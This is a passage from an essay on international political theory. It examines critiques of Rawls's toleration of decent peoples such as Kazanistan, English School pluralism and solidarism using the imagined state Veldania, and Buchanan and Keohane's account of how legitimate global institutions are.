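Porter (2012), in *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, replies that the critics have misidentified what the domestic and international cases have in common. On his reading, Rawls began with the principle that liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with the liberal principles that apply to them, rather than with a view about which societies deserve toleration. Some of those who comply cannot accept a fully liberal argument for the principles, so liberals must look for an argument they can accept. This applies both to a devout citizen who supports the constitution for reasons drawn from her faith and to a decent people that keeps the law of peoples.

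This does explain why liberals should offer Kazanistan reasons instead of orders. But a decent people complies with the liberal principles that apply to it only if those principles are the undemanding ones on Rawls's list. If the law of peoples required free speech and equal political rights, Kazanistan would be in breach. Maffettone (2015), in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, considers Porter's answer strong but notes that it leaves open which principles decent peoples should have to accept. A cosmopolitan could also use Porter's principle against Kazanistan, because the Christian there obeys the rules that apply to her too, and it is hard to see what justification anyone has offered her.

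### Persons or peoples behind the veil

Rawls had representatives of liberal peoples choose the principles of the law of peoples first, behind the veil of ignorance. Thomas Pogge, whom Tan quotes, found it "quite unclear" why they would settle for Rawls's short list of human rights. Their own societies guarantee free speech and democratic participation, so one would expect them to include these rights in the principles. If they did, decent peoples could not join.

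Rawls replied, as he did to calls for sanctions, that this assumes the point in dispute. Tan thinks the reply itself begs the question, because the exercise was supposed to determine whether decent peoples deserve toleration, and the parties cannot keep the list short to accommodate them. Charles Beitz similarly objected that Rawls treated the toleration of decent peoples as something any theory must accept, when he should have tested it.

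Rawls's defenders have looked for reasons that do not refer to decent peoples. Samuel Freeman, as Tan reports, argues that the representatives aim only to secure justice in their own societies. They want other countries to respect basic human rights, because regimes that abuse their own people tend to endanger their neighbours too, but they don't need those countries to be liberal.

Maffettone adds two reasons. The first is that liberal peoples would gain nothing by repeating liberal rights in the law of peoples, because they already protect those rights at home. This reasoning seems to exclude basic human rights too, since liberal peoples also protect those at home, yet Rawls's sixth principle includes them. Freeman could answer that the sixth principle guards against outlaw states, but outlaw states belong to nonideal theory, and Maffettone refuses to let critics use nonideal dangers to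 justify a longer list of rights.

Maffettone's second reason is better: anything in the law of peoples becomes other countries' business. Suppose a liberal country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks restricts speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. If free speech were a principle of international justice, the Society of Peoples would have a say in whether the restriction went too far. Liberal peoples have an interest in deciding such questions for themselves, so they have their own reason to keep the list of human rights short, and accepting decent peoples is a by-product. This answers the accusation that Rawls shortened the list to please non-liberals. It doesn't show that the list should be as short as his, because a principle could protect free speech in general terms and let each country work out the details. Maffettone claims only that there is a trade-off between entrenching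 rights and self-government, and that critics have to argue about it openly.

Tan uses another cosmopolitan argument against Freeman. If representatives of peoples have no reason to protect Kazanistan's dissenters, the wrong parties are behind the veil of ignorance. Beitz and Pogge had earlier redesigned Rawls's thought experiment to represent all the world's people as individuals, and Andrew Kuper called for a "law of persons". Tan also counts Simon Caney and Darrel Moellendorf among Rawls's cosmopolitan critics. A representative who speaks for one person without knowing her country has to consider that she might be the Christian in Kazanistan. Tan argues that she would want liberal rights everywhere, because everyone has an interest in being free to form and revise their own idea of a good life.

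Rawls rejected this version, which puts persons behind the veil, because it assumes the liberal idea of free and equal citizens. He had a point, but his own version also assumes its result, since decent peoples keep their standing only if peoples are represented instead of persons. The thought experiment cannot settle which of the two to represent, so we still have to decide how much a society's self-government should count against the liberties of its members.

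Two writers give it considerable weight. In *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*, Freeman (2006) defends Rawls's view that political justice is grounded in social cooperation. On this view, human rights are among the conditions that make cooperation possible, and liberal peoples should not impose further requirements on a decent people that respects these rights, pursues a common good and keeps the law of peoples.

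Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, notes that the members of a political society together make laws about property and family life, tax and punish one another, and may conscript their young to fight. Americans therefore take a responsibility for what happens in Mississippi that they don't take for what happens in Ontario. If a society listens to all its members and still goes wrong, Macedo thinks the mistake is "theirs to make", a phrase he credits to Arthur Applbaum. David Reidy's argument, described earlier, is similar.

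Macedo adds the condition that the people, "all of them", must be ruling themselves, and every group must have a voice. He is also wary of rulers who claim to speak for their culture. Lee Kuan Yew, the Singaporean leader, argued that Asian societies put family and community ahead of free expression. Macedo cites Jack Donnelly's reply that if this were so, Asians could be trusted to use the same rights in their own way.

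A Christian in Kazanistan is a test case for this condition. She is consulted about decisions she can never make, and whether that counts as ruling herself is close to the original dispute. Macedo thinks inclusion, a voice and responsive officials are enough. Cosmopolitans will reply that Kazanistan's Christians have to live with mistakes made by another group.

Maffettone thinks a liberal can value a people's self-government even if only individuals matter in the end. On this view, a group's right to govern itself can rest entirely on what it does for its members, without treating the group as a kind of person. This is convincing as far as it goes, and it removes one quick cosmopolitan objection. But it makes the strength of the right depend on whether the group serves all its members or only some, and Maffettone does not weigh this.

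### The charge of incoherence

Neufeld and Caney have pressed a different criticism, that Rawls's account of decent peoples contradicts what he wrote about democracies. Maffettone reconstructs it, drawing mostly on Neufeld, from three claims in *Political Liberalism*:

1. In a democratic society, people will always hold a diversity of religious, moral and philosophical doctrines.
2. Only the oppressive use of state power could keep them all loyal to one doctrine.
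3. A democratic regime lasts only if its citizens support it freely.

Kazanistan also contains several religions and political dissent, and organises its politics around one doctrine. The second claim implies that only oppression could hold it together. Yet Rawls described it as a country whose members support it freely and whose institutions deserve respect.

Maffettone replies that calling a state "oppressive" presupposes a standard for how states ought to use their power. Every state curbs some differences, for instance by making all children attend school, and most of this is not oppression. *Political Liberalism* used a liberal standard, on which enforcing one doctrine is oppressive because it requires violating the basic liberties of a democracy. Applying that standard to Kazanistan assumes that every society should be liberal, which is what the argument was meant to show.

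Maffettone adds that Rawls was describing what happens under free institutions. People who can speak, read and associate freely end up disagreeing deeply, even when they reason carefully and in good faith. Under decent institutions they might disagree less, and the government might not need to coerce anyone to preserve a shared doctrine. He doesn't claim that such a society would be uniform, or that its government could simply suppress any remaining differences.

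The reply answers the charge of contradiction, because Rawls's three claims were about democracies and do not imply that Kazanistan is oppressive without a further premise. But the reply does not show that Kazanistan is free of oppression, and Maffettone concedes that liberals could hardly respect it if it were oppressive.

One can test this without a liberal standard by asking whether Kazanistan could preserve its official doctrine while meeting Rawls's own standard of decency. Since it must allow freedom of thought, some Muslims there would presumably lose their faith over several generations, and others would come to think that their religion supports equal citizenship. Kazanistan could accept this and change, perhaps into a liberal society, as Rawls hoped. Or it could discourage these people from publishing and organising, which Rawls's short list of human rights does not forbid. The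 doctrine would then survive because the state had made it hard to argue against, which looks like oppression even by a standard much weaker than liberalism.

The suggestion that people would disagree less has a similar weakness, because it matters why they disagree less. People who have considered the alternatives and kept their faith support the regime freely. But if they have never been able to hear the alternatives, an outsider can infer little from their agreement, which was Tan's worry about societies without visible dissent. So Rawls was consistent, but whether a decent society can last without oppression depends on how it treats people who change their minds, and his criteria don't address that enough.

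Neufeld also argues that equal civic respect is the right principle for citizens' public relations with one another in every pluralist society, and that most decent hierarchical societies are pluralist. This argument openly applies liberal principles beyond liberal countries, so it can't be faulted for assuming them covertly. Maffettone does not try to answer it in full. He responds to universal claims of this kind by saying that liberals are committed both to justifying rules to those who must live under them and to liberal justice, and that these commitments conflict abroad. He does not say which should take priority.

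### Women, minorities and internal critics

Martha Nussbaum objected that Rawls gave some groups great power over individuals merely because those groups lived in one place and were strong enough to form a state. A liberal would not let a religious community inside a democracy deny its women political equality. In a passage Macedo quotes, Nussbaum wrote that Rawls gave no reason to treat the same group differently "when it manages to form a state". Allen Buchanan similarly complained that Rawls, by focusing on peoples, gave "short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities".

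Macedo answers Nussbaum by listing what a state does that a religious community inside it does not, such as making binding law, punishing crime and raising an army. These differences show that states are morally special, but they also support Nussbaum's argument. A state that can tax, imprison and conscript its members has more power over them than a church, which would normally be a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

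Macedo also argues that women in traditional but modernising societies often prefer gradual change. He says they value their membership in the society as well as their own advancement, and may not want outsiders to intervene if others listen to them. This is plausible about many women, but he offers it as an impression and cites no survey. The argument also bears mainly on intervention, since a woman who opposes foreign troops in her country might still welcome foreign governments agreeing that she is right.

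Rawls rejected the charge that his law of peoples seemed to allow the oppression of women. When Erin Kelly summarised for him, in August 1994, a draft by the legal scholar Fernando Tesón that made this charge, Rawls wrote "NO" in the margin. *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (Idris 2020), a study of Rawls's papers, reports the note and suggests that disagreements like this one may have led him toward the subject of women and consultation in Islam.

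Other critics object to how little Rawls hoped for. He wrote that something like Kazanistan was the best "we can realistically – and coherently – hope for". *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (Tasioulas 2002) calls this a counsel of despair and criticises the short list of human rights behind it. To someone who wants to reform a decent society from inside, it matters whether outsiders regard her aims as part of a just world or as one local preference among several. Rawls hoped she would succeed, but his theory does not require outsiders to see her country's present arrangements as an international injustice.

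Williams argues in *War and Global Public Reason* that tolerating decent societies could also harm people outside them. If peoples may not use reasons in their dealings that a decent but inegalitarian people would reject, they must stay neutral on whether all persons have equal worth. But a government at war has to judge whether the harm it will do is proportionate to its aim, and Williams thinks this is impossible unless everyone's life counts. The argument may overstate what neutrality requires, since a decent people already secures the right to life for everyone in its territory and could deny someone high office without believing her death matters less.

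### Why the example was Muslim

Some criticism concerns Rawls's example, Kazanistan. Rawls had been working on the law of peoples since 1992, and Idris found that he invented Kazanistan only in March 1998, during the final revisions. By then he had collected a folder of readings on Islam. It included German newspaper articles about Islam and democracy, and an essay by the historian Roy Mottahedeh on political consultation in the Middle East of the ninth to eleventh centuries.

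Idris objects that Rawls drew on a narrow selection of texts, conversations and political debates, ignored the politics of those sources, and presented the result as a timeless abstraction. Rawls also took his philosophical justification for consulting groups from Hegel, who, Idris notes, had developed his view of consultation by contrasting Europe with a despotic East.

The selection is also odd because Rawls had read and admired a Muslim argument for liberal institutions a year before he invented Kazanistan, a Muslim country without them. In February 1997 he told the philosopher Onora O'Neill about a "fascinating" book by Abdullahi an-Na'im, who argued that Muslims must reform Islamic law to allow constitutional democracy and the equality of men and women. A reader who knows Islam only through Kazanistan would not guess that such arguments exist.

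Idris's companion article, *The Kazanistan Papers* (2020), connects the example to the "Muslim question", the tendency of European and American thinkers to treat Muslims as a problem for liberal politics to solve. *Murad Idris's The Kazanistan Papers* (2025), published in the journal *Tabayyun*, uses the archival findings to criticise Rawls's position on Islam more broadly, and relates that position to his engagement with the Bosnian war and the Palestinian cause.

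None of this refutes Rawls's principles, which would be the same if Kazanistan were Catholic or Confucian. But Kazanistan is his only detailed picture of a decent people, and it is much of what persuades readers that such a society is possible. If readers find it plausible partly because of what they already assume about Muslims, it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Judging and intervening

Many people who sympathise with the dissenter still fear the consequences of cosmopolitanism. If only liberal societies are in good standing, liberal states may think they have a licence to invade the rest. Tan responds by borrowing the philosopher Will Kymlicka's distinction between judging a society unjust and enforcing that judgement. Toleration, as Tan uses the term, sets the limits of judgement, and the question of when force is permissible is separate.

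An unfavourable judgement is necessary to justify intervention but far from sufficient. The wrong must be severe and urgent. The intervening states must also have proper authority, a right intention, and a reasonable chance of success without doing disproportionate harm, and they must have tried peaceful means first. Tan regards these as moral conditions, not just prudential ones, and thinks few wars for democratic rights could meet them. Invasions also provoke resentment that can strengthen the conservatives who oppose reformers. Tesón, whom readers had taken to be more willing to intervene, later wrote that a regime's illegitimacy alone does not justify intervention.

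The distinction also helps explain why Rawls's list of human rights is so short. Tan, drawing on Beitz, argues that if violating a human right can make a state liable to attack, the list should be very short, because governments already start wars too easily. If human rights are instead standards for judging whether a state is legitimate, a longer list is much less dangerous. People may therefore disagree about which rights belong on the list partly because they disagree about what the list is for.

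Tan would have liberal governments openly criticise decent ones and negotiate with them over reform. He would also support educational and cultural exchanges. Governments could offer trade incentives and, under appropriate conditions, disincentives. They could also reserve membership of trade blocs for countries that reform, as the European Union does by requiring applicants to have liberal democratic institutions. Tan thinks the criticism should go both ways, so the United Nations should be free to discuss the American death penalty.

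Tan denies that this programme is imperialist, arguing that cosmopolitans appeal to other peoples' reason and stay open to correction. This defence works well for debate and exchange but less well for trade penalties, because a penalty can work whether or not the target accepts the argument behind it. Rawls could fairly object that threatening a small country with the loss of its main export market is not reasoning with it.

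### Standing, treaties and joint rules

A democracy can deny a government equal standing and still deal with it. Tan says that membership of the Society of Peoples is a moral status, and he would keep non-liberal states in the United Nations, where countries can settle disputes without war. A democracy that took this view could still sign an arms treaty with Kazanistan and consider itself bound by it.

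Tan and Pogge extend the criticism to some agreements. Tan argues that if a state fails the liberal standard, other peoples need not treat its government as the proper voice of its people merely because it is in control. At present any government in control can borrow in the country's name and sell its natural resources. Pogge suggests, and Tan follows him, that others need not recognise an authoritarian regime's right to do either.

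The arguments described here from the other critics (Beitz, Caney, Kuper, Moellendorf, Neufeld, Nussbaum, Buchanan and Tasioulas) concern equal standing and the rights that should go with it. Someone could accept all of them and still think that a democracy should agree to a weapons ban with Kazanistan and keep to it. Whether Pogge's reasoning about loans also applies to treaties depends on what gives rulers the power to sign for their people, which a later section considers.

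Rawls and cosmopolitans disagree more clearly about who should help write the rules. If liberal countries drafted a treaty and presented it to Kazanistan to accept or refuse, Rawls would say they had wronged an equal. A cosmopolitan would say Kazanistan's government had no claim to take part in the drafting. But Kazanistan's people would have to live with the treaty too, and if their government is absent, the drafters may not include anyone who knows or cares how it will affect them. A cosmopolitan who takes those people seriously has a reason to include their government, and to look for ways of hearing from the people it does not speak for.

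## The English School argument for rules of coexistence

Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics both judge a society's standing largely by how it treats its own members, though they disagree about how well it has to treat them. English School writers begin with how states treat one another. The school grew out of a committee of British scholars and officials that first met in 1959, chaired by the historian Herbert Butterfield. Roy Jones, a critic, gave the school its name in 1981, when he proposed closing it down. The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, traces the expression "middle-ground ethics" to this school. Butterfield, Martin Wight and Hedley Bull looked for a balance between moral limits on states and their real interests.

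The English School's central claim is that states can form a society without a common government and without resembling one another. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull distinguished a system of states, whose members merely have to take each other into account, from a society of states, whose members recognise some common interests and values, regard common rules as binding, and take part in common institutions. In Bull's terms, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a society during the Cold War, though a thin one. Each hoped that the other's form of government would disappear, but they kept embassies in each other's capitals and negotiated treaties.

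Bull thought Thomas Hobbes's comparison of sovereigns to individuals living without government, who can have no industry or law because anyone may kill anyone, was misleading. Even a weak neighbour can kill a person in his sleep, but states can seldom destroy one another at one blow. States can therefore manage without a ruler better than individuals can. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, and Bull spent much of his career on how rivals might control them.

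### Bull's goals and institutions

Bull argued that every society, whatever its other aims, pursues three elementary goals:

- *life*: some security against violence that kills or injures;
- *truth*: some assurance that people will keep promises and carry out agreements;
- *property*: some stability in who possesses what.

He called them elementary because people who achieved none of them would hardly have a society. He did not claim that they always take priority over other goals, or that a society which achieves all three is just; a slave-owning society can achieve them.

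States limit violence by claiming a monopoly on it and by accepting restrictions on when and how they use it. They keep promises under the rule that treaties are binding, and they stabilise possession by recognising each other's sovereignty over territory. Bull added some goals specific to international society, including the independence of each member and the survival of the society itself. These goals can conflict. For example, Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland in the late eighteenth century partly to preserve the balance of power among themselves.

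None of these goals depends on how a state chooses its rulers. A one-party state can benefit from stable borders and reliable treaties as much as a democracy can.

Bull held that five institutions serve these goals, and by "institutions" he meant settled practices more than organisations such as the United Nations. The balance of power prevents any one state from dictating to the rest. International law sets out the rules, and diplomacy lets governments communicate and negotiate. Bull included war because states had sometimes fought limited wars to enforce rules or to stop a would-be conqueror, though he also saw it as a threat to the whole society of states.

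The fifth institution is the management of international affairs by the great powers. They contribute to order by preserving the balance among themselves, controlling crises and limiting wars. They also use their influence over smaller states, separately or together, to settle matters that might otherwise cause trouble. For Bull, a great power has military strength, and other states accept that it has special rights and duties.

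This argument gives some one-party states more than an equal voice. If a rule about dangerous weapons cannot work unless the Soviet Union observes it, the Soviet Union has to help write it, whether or not its government deserves to. A small and blameless democracy may learn of the rule afterwards. Bull knew that this arrangement was hard to reconcile with the legal equality of states, and he thought great powers could keep their role only if others found their conduct acceptable. In a 1980 essay, *The Great Irresponsibles?*, he concluded that both superpowers fell short. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment of his work, also stresses that great powers can both sustain and undermine order. It adds that his view that transnational activity matters little beside relations between states is no longer defensible. That is a serious gap for any rule about things that private companies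 make and sell across borders.

Bull wrote that order among all humanity is more fundamental than order among states, because the ultimate members of human society are individuals. He did not value states for their own sake. Cosmopolitans would agree, but Bull disagreed with them about what would help individuals. He feared that attempts to replace the society of states would leave people less safe.

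### Arms control between adversaries

Bull's first book, *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), took a similar approach to weapons. Bull thought that conflict leads states to arm, rather than the reverse, so states that could agree to disarm completely would have little need to. He was therefore more hopeful about arms control than about general disarmament, which many people then hoped for and in which all states would give up most of their arms. He used "arms control" to mean any restraint that states exercise together over the number, type, deployment or use of their weapons, which may leave them with as many weapons as before.

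Arms control in this sense is cooperation between states that remain adversaries. Two nuclear rivals each want to prevail, but neither wants an accidental war or a new weapon that would give the other a reason to strike first. They can cooperate on these shared interests while competing over everything else, and neither has to accept that the other's rulers are entitled to govern.

Rawls would have classed most such bargains as a *modus vivendi*. Bull's theory leaves room for agreements that are more stable than that but still fall short of Rawls's "stability for the right reasons". A government may keep a treaty because cheating would bring retaliation this year. It may also have reason to keep a treaty that has become inconvenient, because it expects to need other treaties later and wants promises in general to stay reliable. This second motive is still self-interest, but it need not disappear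 whenever the balance of power shifts.

A bargain that makes two rivals safer can still be unfair to other states. In a 1976 article, *Arms Control and World Order*, Bull complained that the superpowers' arms control tended to protect their own position. States outside such a bargain might reasonably ask why they should respect limits that the strongest states had designed for their own benefit.

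### The pluralist case

In a 1966 essay, Bull distinguished two views of how much states can agree on. Pluralists hold that they can agree only on minimal rules for living side by side. Solidarists hold that they also share some standards of justice, or could come to share them, and may enforce them together. Bull leaned towards pluralism. According to the website E-IR, he urged caution about solidarist policies that might not reflect a consensus among all members of the society of states.

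The political theorist John Williams (2016), in *Pluralism, the English School and the Challenge of Normative Theory*, identifies three claims that pluralists usually make. The first is that order rests on consensus between states. The second is that states differ greatly in their ethical beliefs. The third, which follows from the other two, is that the consensus is fragile and that pushing it in a "progressive" direction is dangerous.

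Robert Jackson's *The Global Covenant* (2000) is the best-known restatement of this position since Bull. A 2013 blog post by IR Folks from Times Past, also titled *The Global Covenant*, reproduces part of his introduction. Jackson held that every state leader has the same ethical duty to obey international law, whether the state is rich or poor, Christian or Muslim, democratic or not. In his view, differences between states matter for prudence, since a great power has responsibilities that a small state lacks, but they do not change the basic rules.

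Jackson took his list of basic rules from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which Western democracies had negotiated with the communist states of Eastern Europe. The first six of its ten principles concern sovereignty, force, frontiers and non-intervention, and respect for human rights comes seventh. Jackson read this order as a ranking. The order is weak evidence for that reading, because the signatories also declared that all ten principles were of primary significance and that they would apply them equally. The United Nations Charter gave him stronger support, because it forbids members to use force against another state's territory or independence and bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters.

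Jackson also made a moral argument, which the political theorist Catherine Lu (2001) set out in a review for the Carnegie Council. He valued freedom and distrusted paternalism. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, he argued that individuals can act for themselves only if their state is politically independent. He thought a society of separate states suits human beings, who are diverse and imperfect, because nobody has the right to impose a doctrine on everyone or to command everyone. The argument works best where a state's independence gives people some control over their lives, and it gives a prisoner of conscience little.

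R. J. Vincent, a student of Bull's, defended the rule against intervention in his early work. He defined intervention narrowly, as a coercive act with a beginning and an end, aimed at another state's structure of authority. This definition excludes criticism and ordinary diplomatic pressure. In *Nonintervention and International Order*, first published in 1974, Vincent (2015) concluded that the principle of non-intervention could and must remain viable, even though states often broke it. He later compared the international society that pluralists describe to an egg-box, designed to keep fragile things apart.

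Terry Nardin's *International pluralism and the rule of law* (2000) adds a theory of law to this picture. Nardin distinguishes rules that people adopt to achieve a particular result from rules that constrain them whatever results they want. If some neighbours form a club to build a swimming pool, the club's rules make sense only for people who want a pool, but the rule against walking through someone else's house applies to all the neighbours. In an earlier book, *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), Nardin called associations based on the first kind of rule "purposive" and those based on the second "practical". He thinks international society is fundamentally practical. States pursue their own ends, and the law stops them from coercing each other into serving those ends.

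Nardin also denies that consent is the ultimate source of international law's authority. A treaty binds states only if there is already a rule that agreements are binding, and a further agreement could not create that rule because it would need the same rule to be binding itself. A democracy and a one-party state therefore rely on this rule, which neither of them made, when they exchange promises.

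A weapons ban is hard to classify under Nardin's distinction. States adopt it to bring about a result, so it looks more like the rules of the pool club. Nardin allows law to serve such purposes, but he writes that an interest group cannot justly impose its purposes on people who do not share them. If the same holds for states, a group of democracies could not justly draft a ban for its own ends and force it on a one-party state that had never agreed to it. The democracies might reply that the weapon endangers everyone, so banning it is more like the rule against entering other people's houses. That argument is better, but it commits them to accepting the ban themselves, since Nardin's rules of coexistence subject all states to the same law.

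### A state that keeps its promises and jails its critics

The English School differs from Rawls most clearly over a state that behaves well abroad and badly at home. Imagine a country called Veldania. Its ruling council consults nobody and jails both its critics and the members of a minority church it has banned. But Veldania has never attacked a neighbour. It pays its debts, protects foreign diplomats, and has dismantled a class of missile on the date it promised, with foreign inspectors watching.

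Rawls would exclude Veldania from his Society of Peoples. It fails the test of decency both by consulting nobody and by persecuting a church, and because the persecution is systematic, it is an outlaw state even though it is peaceful. Liberal and decent peoples may press it to change. They could still sign a missile treaty with it, but as a *modus vivendi*, not as an agreement between equals who respect each other. Cosmopolitans would also refuse equal standing to Veldania, and to Kazanistan, which persecutes nobody.

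For Jackson and Nardin, Veldania is a full member of international society. It has the same obligations to other states as they have to it, and the same right to negotiate new rules. Pluralists would object more to a liberal democracy that abandoned its missile treaty than to Veldania, which kept its own.

Nardin slightly exaggerates the contrast in summarising Rawls. He reads Rawls as saying that coercion, not law, governs every state that is not well-ordered, and that other states may use force against it as an outlaw. But Rawls allowed coercion only against outlaw states, and intervention against them only in grave cases.

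Rawls and the pluralists disagree partly because they have different ideas of standing. For Rawls, granting a society equal standing expresses respect for its moral character, while a pluralist can grant Veldania membership without implying approval of its rulers. Someone could therefore deny Veldania equal standing in Rawls's sense and still grant it membership. But the two sides also disagree about what other countries may do. Rawls would allow sanctions over the jailed believers, while a strict pluralist would regard their treatment as a domestic matter unless Veldania had accepted an international obligation that covers it.

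### The solidarist objection

Solidarists find that last answer intolerable. According to E-IR, Bull first used the word solidarism for the idea that states should act together to enforce international rules and protect human rights. It rests on the view that people belong to humanity before they belong to states, so a right such as not being arbitrarily killed matters more than the rule against intervention.

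Nicholas Wheeler's *Saving Strangers* (2000) tested the rule against actual emergencies, including Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of well over a million people between 1975 and 1979. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and overthrew the regime within weeks. It acted partly in response to attacks across its border and did not present the invasion as a rescue, but the invasion ended the killing. Most governments condemned it as a breach of sovereignty, and the United Nations General Assembly voted to let the ousted regime keep Cambodia's seat. The rules of coexistence therefore protected mass murderers even after they had lost power, and Vietnam, which broke those rules, was itself a one-party state.

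Wheeler argued that such interventions can be legitimate if there is a supreme humanitarian emergency, force is the last resort, its use is proportionate, and it will probably do more good than harm. Lu used Rwanda to make a similar objection to Jackson. She recalled 1994 television footage of Tutsis begging a Western camera crew to help them escape, and asked whether it would have been paternalistic to rescue them. If Jackson values sovereignty because it serves human freedom and equality, he has to care when it undermines them. Lu noted that he admitted his international society leaves room for tyrannies, but she was disappointed by how little he said about holding their rulers accountable.

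Vincent had meanwhile changed his mind. Gonzalez-Pelaez and Buzan (2003), in *A viable project of solidarism?*, trace how he came to think that states would strengthen their sovereignty by meeting a common minimum of human rights. He thought a state that outraged "the conscience of mankind" through mass violence against its own citizens should temporarily lose the protection of non-intervention. He restricted this to extraordinary cases, which would plainly include Cambodia's killing fields but probably not Veldania's jails.

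Vincent argued in *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986) that people everywhere have basic rights to security and subsistence. For everyday purposes he preferred to begin with food, and he called starvation the "resident emergency" of international society. *Prudence and principle in international society*, a study of that book, explains that most societies could agree on freedom from starvation despite their ideological differences, whereas Western ideas of individual liberty might divide them badly, especially if talk of rights led to talk of intervention. This kind of solidarism needs governments of different kinds to write standards together. Gonzalez-Pelaez and Buzan count 142 states, including China but not the United States, that had ratified the 1966 covenant recognising a right to be free from hunger. They also report that practice fell short of the covenant. Some 800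 million people were hungry in 1996, when governments met in Rome and pledged to halve the number by 2015.

The objection therefore weakens the case for an absolute rule against intervention much more than the case for agreements with oppressive governments. Nardin, though a pluralist, accepts that gross violations of human rights can justify coercion by outsiders. No solidarist argument described here implies that a democracy should have refused a missile treaty with Veldania. But pluralists tend to understate the harm that membership does. Each routine courtesy Veldania's rulers receive as members, from a seat at a conference to a state visit, may help them at home and so harm their prisoners.

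### The standard of civilisation

Pluralists reply that the society of states has tried judging its members' domestic institutions before. In the nineteenth century, European governments and jurists treated a non-European country as a full member only if it met a "standard of civilisation". According to Gerrit Gong's reconstruction in a 1984 book, the country had to protect life, property and freedom of trade and worship, above all for foreigners. It also needed an efficient administration, courts, permanent diplomatic relations, and customs that Europeans found acceptable, which ruled out polygamy.

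Countries that failed the test received worse terms. From the 1840s Western powers obtained treaties under which their citizens in China answered to their own consuls rather than Chinese courts. Japan had to accept similar treaties in 1858. It rewrote its legal codes on European models and was rid of the foreign courts by 1899, but Britain and the United States kept their courts in China until 1943. Jackson, who had studied African politics, considered a worldwide society of legally equal states a moral achievement because it refuted this standard, as Lu acknowledges.

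The history gives good reason to distrust powerful countries that judge others by a standard they wrote themselves. European governments cared most about the parts of the standard that protected European merchants, and they didn't apply it to themselves. No one proposed consular courts in Brussels in response to the atrocities in King Leopold's Congo. A liberal government that withholds equal standing from Veldania should at least ask whether it would do the same to an ally.

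But the history is less favourable to pluralism than Jackson's account suggests. Edward Keene, in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), argued that European states tolerated one another while imposing "civilisation" on everyone else, so the rules of coexistence and the rules of empire operated side by side for centuries. Jackson himself observed that states lost their rights of conquest and colonisation only in the twentieth century. The people who brought that about demanded racial equality and self-determination, which are claims of justice and not only of order, so solidarists can reasonably count the result as their own success.

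A new standard does not have to repeat the old one's faults. Jack Donnelly argued in 1998 that human rights had become something like a new standard of civilisation, and he defended them as one. The old standard was so objectionable largely because Europeans wrote it, judged others by it and exempted themselves. Governments from every region could write a standard that binds its authors, though oppressive governments among them would try to weaken it. Williams notes that Russia, China and many post-colonial states have resisted or reworked the Responsibility to Protect, a 2001 doctrine that allows outsiders to intervene when a state fails to protect its population from atrocities. Bull's warning about acting without consensus still has some force.

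### Why diversity might be worth protecting

One weakness of the pluralist case is that Bull and Jackson treated ethical diversity mainly as an obstacle to agreement. If that is all it is, states should welcome any peaceful change that makes them more alike. Andrew Hurrell, another member of the school, concluded that pluralism was no longer viable as a moral position, though it might still help to explain how non-liberal states behave.

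Williams tries to rescue it by arguing that diversity has value in itself. He thinks pluralists have looked for diversity in the wrong place. His earlier article, *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory*, took up David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah's phrase "the Westphalian deferral". They mean that the European settlement of 1648 never resolved how people of different faiths could live together, but left each ruler to deal with the problem within his own borders. The differences between states are therefore only some of the differences between people, and a government may be suppressing the rest.

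Williams holds that diversity is a feature of human communities, and that most people belong to several at once, such as a faith, a language group, a profession and a country. He also holds that one understands a structure of power best from the position of its victims. He borrows this principle from subaltern studies, a movement that began among historians of India. Pluralists have usually relied instead on the testimony of statesmen.

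This gives pluralism an ethical basis, but it also changes what pluralism can defend. A ban on conquest still makes sense, because conquerors tend to destroy the communities they absorb. The argument gives Veldania's rulers much less support. The banned church is one of the communities Williams values, and by jailing its members the council reduces the diversity that would justify leaving Veldania alone. Negotiators who took his view seriously would want to hear from the church as well as the council when drafting a common rule. Bull's reason for inviting the council would still hold, since only the council can order the missiles dismantled.

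## The argument that rules should be judged by how they are made and what they do

The fourth group of writers starts with the rule itself and the body that runs it, because a rule that oppressive governments helped to write may save many lives, and one written entirely by admirable governments can still do harm.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) is a well-known statement of this view. Allen Buchanan is the philosopher who accused Rawls of neglecting dissenters, and Robert Keohane is a political scientist who studies why states cooperate. They wrote about bodies that issue rules and penalize breaking them, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. In their view, if an institution is legitimate, there is a moral reason to follow even the rules one dislikes. Similarly, someone who has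 agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even those they find silly.

The standard for judging rules is deliberately lower than justice. Countries disagree about what a just trading system would look like, so no trade body could work if each country supported only its own ideal. Without working institutions, there would be little progress towards justice.

### Consent from governments that lack authority

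Under treaty law, a state's consent is valid whoever governs it. Buchanan and Keohane think state consent cannot settle whether an institution is morally legitimate. They argue that many states are themselves illegitimate because they are undemocratic and systematically violate human rights. When one of these states signs, "there is no legitimacy to transfer" to the institution it is joining.

This plainly covers Veldania, the imaginary state that jails its critics. It is less clear whether it covers Kazanistan, whose rulers respect basic rights and consult every group. Lack of democracy and abuse of rights appear together in the argument, but a later passage implies that a state needs democracy to be legitimate.

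Buchanan and Keohane argue that requiring universal consent would give every tyranny a veto. One could defend the requirement as a way to protect weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are a majority in most international bodies and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies than inside them.

They give more weight to the consent of democracies, but don't consider it sufficient either. A poor democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent is not very voluntary. Officials in any large organisation also make many decisions that voters never hear about. Elected governments answer to their own voters, who may care little about foreigners. Since democracies tend to be richer than other countries, a body that answered only to them might neglect the world's poorest people.

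Buchanan and Keohane therefore argue that an institution should be strongly presumed illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. A few democracies may still stay out, as Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002. One-party states may take part, and the institution may need them to, but their consent is not required in the same way and does not give the institution its right to rule.

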